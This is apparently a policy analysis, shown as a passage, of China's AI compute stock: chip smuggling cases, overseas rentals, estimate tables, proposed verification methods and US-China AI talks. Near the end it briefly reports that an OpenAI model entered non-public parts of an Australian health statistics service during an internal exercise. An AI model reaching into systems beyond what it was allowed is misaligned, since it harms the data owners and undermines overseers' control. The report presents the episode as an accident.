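Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100e of chips that were diverted from the legal supply chain or went missing. The simulation reduces this figure to account for allegations that may be false and shipments that may not have arrived, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of all smuggling. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

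The other kind comes from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. The simulation multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median result is 700,000 chips.

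The agreement between the two methods is only moderately reassuring, because both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. The most important guess is the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI gives its range as 10% to 80% in the text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%. Averaging the two methods also narrows the final interval, which is justified only if their errors are largely unrelated.

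Earlier estimates are not independent checks either. ChinaTalk built its figure of 452,000 on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, and Epoch AI's market calculation follows the same model. The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates differ mostly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts for about 2.5 H100e.

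Trade records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the two largest smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as ordinary servers that the two customs services recorded differently.

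Direct documentary proof covers far less. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records for July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips. It also found 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. C4ADS considers these figures almost certainly too low because they include only chips named in the documents.

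### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's list of allegations, so the estimate depends heavily on what really happened in them.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as if for its own use. The company allegedly had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to fool inspectors. Surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto the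 replicas.

One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove that Liaw is guilty or that all $2.5 billion of servers reached China. Epoch AI's list counts the full sum as about 141,000 H100e, though the simulation allows for as little as half. The $510 million alone would be about 29,000 H100e.

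The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is weaker. Bloomberg found customs records showing that it had imported about 136,000 chips by November 2025, according to the Thai news outlet Thairath. Nvidia cataloged equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000, or about 111,000 H100e, as possible smuggling. But the shortfall does not show where the chips went, and some might have been in storage or in transit. Nvidia has said that it found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware.

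The official record is also incomplete. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, the Department of Commerce (2026) said it opened an investigation in 2024 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June 2025. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, and the statement announced no charges. A week before the statement, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Commerce had stopped its inquiry. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026).

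Epoch AI's list would shrink from 282,000 to about 60,000 H100e without Megaspeed and with only the $510 million of Supermicro servers. The lower figure is too low to be a best guess, because most smuggling will never reach court, but the difference shows how much of the estimate rests on unproven allegations.

An analyst could easily count some of Megaspeed's chips twice. The company imported 136,000 chips, of which Nvidia found 86,000. Those 86,000 may belong under renting, because Megaspeed legally rented chips to Alibaba. An estimate that counted all 136,000 as rented and then added the missing 50,000 as smuggled would count those 50,000 twice.

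### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad because US rules mostly covered the movement of hardware. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

ChinaTalk estimates that there are about a million rented H100e. It starts from known projects in Southeast Asia, the largest of which is a ByteDance cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. It then adds ranges for other regions and multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. That multiplier has the same weakness as the detection rate for smuggling.

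Estimating from supply does little to narrow the range. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025 and subtracts chips owned by companies that do not rent them out, sales to China, and compute reserved for leading American AI developers. About 9 million remain. Chinese firms share these with every other customer, so 9 million is an upper limit far above any plausible figure for what they rent.

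ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in long-distance communication. That seems too pessimistic for a run that fits in one data center, since the chips need fast links to one another, not to engineers in Beijing. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

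In November 2026 the US government issued a rule to restrict such renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

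This unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centers that share work count as one. To keep a million H100e under the threshold, Chinese firms would have to spread them over more than 1,300 unconnected sites.

The rule gives data centers that already serve Chinese customers 90 days from November 19 to get a license, so its effect will not be clear before February 2027. It also requires licenses for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). American companies there are exempt if they file monthly reports. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt, which could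 matter a great deal for ByteDance because its main product depends on recommendations.

### An estimate for the end of 2026

China's total has grown since ChinaTalk's count. The table adds a year to it and uses Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling through 2025.

| Source of chips | Low (million H100e) | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China through 2025 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Imported legally through 2025 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
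| Smuggled through 2025 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| Made in China in 2026 | 0.65 | 1.14 | 1.81 |
| Smuggled in 2026 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Rented abroad | 0.60 | 1.03 | 1.80 |
| Total | 2.50 | 4.43 | 7.35 |

The figures for 2026 rest on rough assumptions. For Huawei, the low case leaves out every chip with foreign memory, and the high case sets output at 6% of Nvidia's, the largest share that Epoch AI considers plausible. Other Chinese chipmakers are assumed to stay at about 29% of Huawei's total, as before. The central figure for smuggling is half of Epoch AI's median for 2025, because prosecutors have since disrupted several large operations. The figure for rented computing is still ChinaTalk's, for lack of a newer one. The table includes no H200 imports, and every 100,000 H200s imported would add 0.1 million H100e.

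The low total is the sum of the low cases and the high total is the sum of the high cases, so the range of 2.5 to 7.35 million H100e is closer to an outer limit than to a 90% range. About 3.4 million H100e of the central total would be inside China.

An official Chinese figure gives some support to the starting point, the table's estimate of roughly 2 million H100e for chips inside China at the end of 2025. A reader pointed ChinaTalk to a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflop/s at that date. If that is a 16-bit figure, as the later national total probably is, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

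China's total computing power may have grown by almost half in 2026 while its share of the world's total fell. The central estimate is that China had about 15% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Nvidia's expected shipments in 2026 alone would more than double the world total, leaving China with about 10% or less.

### Slower, and harder to see

Export controls have almost certainly slowed China's build-up. Epoch AI notes that China spent almost $18 billion on H20s and got about 220,000 H100e. At about $25,000 each, a typical price in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, the same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s. The difference of about 500,000 is smaller than the median estimate for smuggling, so smugglers may have replaced all the computing power that China lost by buying H20s instead of H100s. But the total loss was surely larger, because without controls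 Chinese firms could also have bought newer chips, and Huawei could have bought memory and better manufacturing equipment.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that China already had enough compute for frontier AI and could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. Nvidia had an interest in selling more to China, and Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, which counts against his argument. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* found that Chinese commentators also acknowledge a shortage of the best computing power.

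The other argument for selling chips is that it would take customers from Huawei and slow China's drive for self-reliance. IFP replies that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's total instead of replacing Chinese ones. The memory shortage makes this convincing for the next few years. IFP calculated that selling the B30A, a Blackwell chip for the Chinese market, would cut the American advantage in newly made compute to less than fourfold, and that large sales by all American chipmakers could put China slightly ahead.

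There is also good evidence that export controls push computing power out of sight. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security thought smuggling was fairly small in late 2023, just after the stricter rules were introduced. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power then rose from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Much of that increase came from better chips, since the number of smuggled chips grew only from 169,000 to 280,000. The H20 ban provides a closer test. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggling in roughly the first three months after the ban began, and gray-market demand seemed to fall when the United States lifted it.

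The uncertainty in the table of four sources follows the same pattern. The high estimate for legal imports is only 1.4 times the low one, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. For smuggled chips, the high estimate is seven times the low one. A chip that moves from legal sale to smuggling still adds to China's computing power, but it becomes harder for analysts to count. H200 licenses would increase China's total computing power but let the United States count it more accurately.

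Under the new rule on renting, the US government would learn things from license applications and monthly reports that cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk. But the rule may also push some Chinese firms to hide behind foreign shell companies, or to turn to smugglers for chips they can no longer rent. Dummy servers have already fooled human inspectors, and a chip that could reveal its location would be harder to fake.

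So far the hidden part has been too small to change which country is ahead. Even the high case in the table is well below Nvidia's output for 2026 alone. The United States can also reduce this uncertainty in a way it couldn't during the missile gap, because American companies designed most of the chips that are hardest to count, and the government can require them to hand over their sales and customer records.

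## Technical verification: what can be checked, and how well

Sales records could show the US government where most American-designed chips went, but China has little reason to trust an American company's records. They also leave out chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. Either government would want verification, meaning checks whose results it could trust without trusting its rival, before it relied on a figure for the other's computing power.

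A state might want to verify three things about its rival: how many AI chips it has and where they are, whether it has undeclared data centers, and whether its declared chips are doing the work it describes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 40% at hidden ones, a state that wanted to cheat would build a hidden site, and the chance of catching it would be 40%.

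Most of the methods described here come from that study, a RAND working paper, and from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Both survey methods that could work, but nobody has yet tested most of them against a government determined to defeat them.

### Counting chips from the factory onward

A chip registry would follow each chip through its life. The factory gives the chip an identity number that is hard to forge and reports it to the registry. Whoever sells or moves the chip reports the transfer, and the data center that installs it reports the address. Inspectors check random samples at every stage, until the owner destroys the chip in front of witnesses. Specialists call this unbroken record a chain of custody. At any point, inspectors can compare the record with what they find:

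unaccounted chips = chips made + imports − exports − chips destroyed − chips found

New chips are easier to check because so few factories make them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory.

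Chips made before the registry existed are much harder to count. The central estimate for chips inside China at the end of 2026 is about 3.4 million H100e, and the lowest and highest estimates are roughly 1.9 and 5.5 million. If China declared 3 million and inspectors found every one, the number unaccounted for would be 400,000 under the central estimate, 2.5 million under the highest and zero under the lowest. The inspection would therefore show that China had at least 3 million H100e, but not how many more it might have.

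This gap would shrink as new chips came to outnumber old ones. If the world's stock doubled every year, hidden chips that make up 10% of it today would make up 2.5% in two years. But better methods would let the owner do more with the same chips, so their importance would fall more slowly than their share.

Another problem is that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on TSMC's dominance, but Chinese factories make Huawei's chips. The main worry is that a known factory could report fewer chips than it makes, since Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today. To prevent underreporting, inspectors would need regular access to the factories and their inventories, which Scher and Thiergart recommend. Records of memory deliveries would provide a second check, because a factory that received enough memory for a million chips but reported making half a million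 would have to explain the difference.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A registry is of little use if owners can move chips after registering them. One remedy is to make each chip prove roughly where it is.

Suppose a company says that its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A server in nearby Singapore sends one of the chips a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the round trip was at most 600 kilometers, so the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. It cannot be in China, because even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

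A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer, because the reply cannot be sped up. One benefit of the method's imprecision is that it can confirm which country a chip is in without revealing the building. It would be less helpful near a border.

The main weakness is the secret key. Anyone who extracted it from a chip could put it in a device in Johor, which would then respond to location checks in place of a chip in China. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand attacks by the most capable governments. They estimate that location checks need two to four years of development, mostly for security, since they consider the signaling straightforward.

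### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require location checks, or something similar, for American chips sold abroad. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. The act became part of the House's final version of the annual defense bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (December 9, 2026). Support grew after lawmakers questioned Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the diversion of the company's chips to China. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, helped divert AI technology to China, but Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

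The Chip Security Act is less strict than descriptions of it as "chip tracking" suggest. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, up from 180 days in the original bill. Commerce could choose the mechanism, and periodic audits of the buyer's site would be enough. Commerce would also have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the final law keeps these deadlines and takes effect in December 2026, the first rules could come as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as December 2030.

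Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips back in time for the visit. Another weakness is that the bill allows but does not require Commerce to record every exported chip's location and user. Such a record would be the start of a registry.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. The association and Foster could both be partly right, because software that catches an ordinary smuggler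 is much easier to build than a system that a hostile government cannot fool.

China has already objected to tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. A year later, Beijing called the move to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the defense bill a threat to global supply chains, but that complaint was about American restrictions in general (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

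Chinese buyers have some reason to worry about tracking in particular. A chip that connects to servers run by an American company might transmit more than its location, or might be disabled remotely. Baker and colleagues warn that an adversary could abuse any mechanism that can disable chips, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

The bill is a poor substitute for mutual verification because it covers only chips that leave the United States. China would learn nothing from it about American data centers, and the United States would learn nothing about chips made in China.

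### Inspecting a data center

On-site inspection requires less new technology and could begin before the data center opens. The International Atomic Energy Agency visits nuclear facilities during construction to compare them with their declared designs and look for hidden rooms and pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centers, where a hidden room could hold undeclared chips.

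Once the site is running, inspectors count the chips and compare their identity numbers with the registry. They do not have to examine every chip. If a share p of the declared chips is missing or fake, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of chips missing or fake | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 |
| 1% | about 300 |
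| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

The number of chips inspectors must check to detect that a given share is missing barely depends on the size of the site. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips were missing, about 300 checks would probably reveal it. But the inspectors must choose which chips to check and be able to recognize a fake. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly moved serial number stickers onto non-working replicas, so inspectors should turn each chip on and have it sign a message instead of reading its label.

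Between visits, cameras could show whether anyone adds, removes or alters chips. Inspectors could also monitor the entrances that equipment passes through, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do at some missile factories. Scher and Thiergart think that concentrating chips in fewer data centers would make all this easier. But it would also leave an attacker with fewer targets to destroy, so a government worried about sabotage might not accept it.

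### Looking for undeclared sites

Random checks cannot find chips that were never on the list. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as violations require less computing power. The table, based on their account, shows what an observer could see at sites of different sizes.

| Computing power | Electricity | Visible cooling |
|---|---|---|
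| 10,000 H100e | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 H100e | about 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100e | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container |

A 2025 test suggests that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody tries to hide them. In the test, software that identifies data centers in satellite images recognized every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all of those below.

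This is a single analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. The test also seems easier than the real task. A government would have to search a whole country and then work out which data centers hold AI chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can show which ones do, but they think searching for data centers might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

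Electricity records would narrow the search, but a steady load of 10 MW could also be a factory, a large hospital or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has at least 137 large mining sites. Sales records help limit how much could be hidden in total. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the rest.

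People may be a better source of evidence of a violation than buildings. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one would. A government could reduce that to about 5% by using 50 loyal staff, each with a 0.1% chance of reporting. These individual probabilities are invented, and colleagues do not make such decisions independently, but the example shows how much the chance of a report depends on the team's size and loyalty.

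Baker and colleagues want formal whistleblower programs in which employees regularly meet foreign inspectors in person, can report anonymously and may receive a reward. Inspectors could also interview staff about their work and look for inconsistencies. Both methods need little new technology, but it is hard to imagine the Chinese or American government welcoming private meetings between its AI engineers and the other's officials. Spying does not need the other government's permission, but an agency may be unable to show its evidence to others without exposing the source.

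AI could weaken these methods. If it takes over more of the engineering, a secret project will need fewer people who might talk, although it will still need people to build and maintain the data center.

How much a missed site matters depends on what the check is for. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would hardly affect the overall balance of computing power, but missing it would be a serious failure under an agreement that banned a particular kind of training, because Baker and colleagues count even a few thousand chips running for several months as large-scale use.

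### What declared chips are doing

Establishing what a chip is working on is the hardest of the three checks. Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, or "layers". Each could in principle cover every part of the problem, and a cheater would have to defeat all the layers in use.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of its own work | A government may find a way to hack its own chips |
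| Network taps | Devices copy samples of the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned equipment |
| Power and heat sensors | Inspectors compare readings with the declared work | The results are imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted messages | Third parties may not be able to check the evidence |

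Security features inside the chip would give the clearest view of what it is doing, because other methods rely on inference from outside. But these features are hard to trust. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security feature in Intel's processors that had a high official certification. Hardware design flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would also have to worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the chips it designed.

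A simpler test is to repeat some of the declared work. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, together with the code and data. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random, repeat the declared computation from the saved copy at the start of each, and compare the result with the next saved copy. The two should be close but may not be identical, because small rounding differences build up. A developer could try to exploit the allowed difference to pass off training that never happened, so inspectors would also need tests for faked code and data.

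The repeated work would have to run in a facility with computers that both sides trust. The inspecting side would supply and guard the machines, so that the developer could not rig the result. The developer's government would control everything leaving the facility, so that nobody could take the model. Ideally, the only information to leave would be whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order."

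Even a perfect match would not rule out undeclared work on the same chips. Inspectors can check for it by comparing the site's total computing time with the time its declared work should have taken. Large amounts of hidden work would make the declared work look too slow or the electricity use too high. But the comparison needs a margin for error, which can be large at a big site. If inspectors could account for 95% of the computing time on 100,000 chips, the other 5% would equal 5,000 chips working full time, so a big declared site could hide more work than a small secret one.

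Training is easy to disguise if inspectors have only power readings. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government might accept 20% slower training if that made it look like ordinary use. They propose taking baseline measurements while an inspector can see the code, then watching for changes.

Where no method gives enough assurance, the chips could be switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require this and have inspectors confirm that the chips stayed off. The check would be reliable, but leaving the chips idle would be very expensive because they could otherwise do useful work.

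### Limiting what goes in and out

Another approach is to restrict how quickly chips can exchange data. The thousands of chips that train a large model constantly send one another huge updates, whereas a model answering questions needs only text to go in and out. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a site into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. Inspectors could check the network equipment without seeing any code.

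They calculated a possible limit from published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024.

| Traffic for one group of 128 chips | Data per second, each way |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Training that economizes on communication | 13.1 megabytes |
| Reading users' text | 85 kilobytes |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes |

In ordinary training, each group had to send about 810 gigabytes of updates every 6.2 seconds. The second row is for better methods, which are assumed to need 100 times less data and exchange it 100 times less often. The proposed limit would make even training with those methods about 100 times slower. It would still let enough data through for text, but it might prevent legitimate work with images or video.

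At the proposed speed, loading the model would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow brief periods of fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. Someone cheating could try to exchange training updates during those periods, but each group would first have to work alone for almost 28,000 steps, compared with only 100 in the economical method in the table.

Limits inside the building would not stop a site from secretly exchanging data with the outside world. Network taps can record what passes through the declared cables, but a government might try to send data another way. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues that shielding, jamming, sensors and surprise inspections could hold hidden traffic to a few thousand bits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, moving a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers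 that make up a model, would be extremely slow:

70 billion parameters × 8 bits = 560 billion bits, or 70 gigabytes

560 billion bits ÷ 5,000 bits a second = 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years

A site under this limit could not secretly bring in or send out such a model quickly enough to be useful. It could also contribute little to training a model jointly with other sites.

The limit would do less to stop secret use of a model that was already inside, because text takes up very little space. Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits for each token (a word or part of a word), so 5 kilobits a second could carry about 25 million tokens a day. That is more than enough for computer code or the results of a research project.

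The limit must also apply to the site as a whole. If 780 groups of 128 chips could each leak 5 kilobits a second to the outside, together they could send the 70-gigabyte model in under two days.

The proposed defenses would cost less than 1% of the price of the computers they protect, according to the 2026 study, but that estimate comes from three weeks of research rather than a working system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from a leading machine learning conference, proposes fingerprinting all data that enters or leaves a cluster through its declared connection. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the chips were used. They would still need other tests to decide whether the work was allowed, and the method does not detect undeclared sites.

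### How soon the methods could be ready

Scher and Thiergart roughly estimated how long different methods would take to develop. They rated every method in the table as highly feasible.

| Method | Estimated development time |
|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips and checking their identity on site | Under 1 year |
| Searching with satellite images | Under 1 year |
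| Monitoring where key specialists work | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data center entrances | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by signal delay | 2–4 years |
| Chips that show signs of tampering | 1–5 years |

These times assume strong political support. Scher and Thiergart published them in November 2024, but the two years since then do not count as two years of serious development. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that hardly anyone was working on most of the specific technical problems. One of the few grant programs they identified provided $4.1 million in 2024 for secure devices to monitor AI chips, and another planned to spend $2 million to $10 million on related hardware.

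Those devices would sit beside an AI chip inside a sealed case and check or restrict its work. Scher and Thiergart expect them to take one to two years to develop, because they could be simpler than the AI chip, and about another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. Building equally strong security into new AI chips might take three to five years.

Parts of the technology already exist. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, to test AI models without exposing confidential information. The pilot used a feature of some current chips that keeps data encrypted and runs only an approved program. It showed that the procedure can work between cooperating organizations, but not that it would resist a government that controls the building and the hardware.

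### What inspectors would learn

The checks closest to ready also reveal the least. A list of data centers and chip counts could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. Checking what the chips are doing is more intrusive because it can involve the model, its code and its training data. Scher and Thiergart think governments might one day guard such information as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. The conflict between monitoring and security that made Cold War arms control difficult would therefore be much worse for this check than for counting chips and data centers.

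Monitoring devices that record network traffic could also be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published design, watch the devices being made, and take random samples apart. The data center's owner could also limit how much information a device sends out. Human inspectors would have escorts, as they do at nuclear sites.

Most of this intrusion is unnecessary if the aim is only to stop each side from overestimating the other's total computing power. The two countries could begin with a registry and random counts, without opening their models or code to inspection. Planners would then have to guess at less of the rival's computing power. A count would not settle fears about what the chips were for, however, and old or unreported Chinese-made chips would still leave a wide margin of error at first.

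## US-China talks and proposals for a verified agreement

Most of these checks need both governments' consent. Trump and Xi held summits in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the US government, they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government has announced anything that covers computing power or includes verification.

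### What the two governments have agreed

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May summit, while Washington issued no parallel statement. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reported that by September the American side had its own proposal, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seeking a way to flag AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, but the proposal covered incidents, not chips or data centers.

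ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical accounts of the September agreement. Each describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The main difference is that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," a term it said both sides had agreed to use, while the Chinese text calls them the "AI Dialogue."

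Bessent later gave a fuller agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the United States expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary did not list these topics. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the agenda contained no commitment to slow AI development.

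The two governments disagree about what such talks should produce. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

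A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said officials held the dialogue's first session during September's trade talks, shortly before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's reference to the "next" exchange also suggests that an earlier one took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had announced a date for the November session as of November 17. The presidents met two days later, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session on AI.

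Neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident, or what should happen after a warning. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

A recent accident shows how the channel could help. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If the model had entered a Chinese government system instead, a quick warning might have kept China from treating it as American hacking. But the warning would have revealed something about what OpenAI's models could do, so each government has a reason to report late or leave things out. The US government also could not have warned China until the company told it about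 the accident.

### Humans in military decisions

The public account of the November understanding comes mainly from Bessent, who described it on television the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports him saying the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." The second promise is much narrower, because a drone that picks its own target might break only the first.

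At the September summit, Xi said publicly that AI development should always remain under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). His statement is more general than Bessent's account and compatible with it, but does not confirm a specific military commitment.

The understanding appears to extend a November 2024 agreement between the two countries on AI in nuclear command and control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on that agreement with official talks about other military uses of AI. Both promises would be hard to verify, because even an inspector who knew the location of every chip could not tell whether an officer had weighed an AI system's recommendation or approved it without reading it.

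### The Safe AI Forum paper

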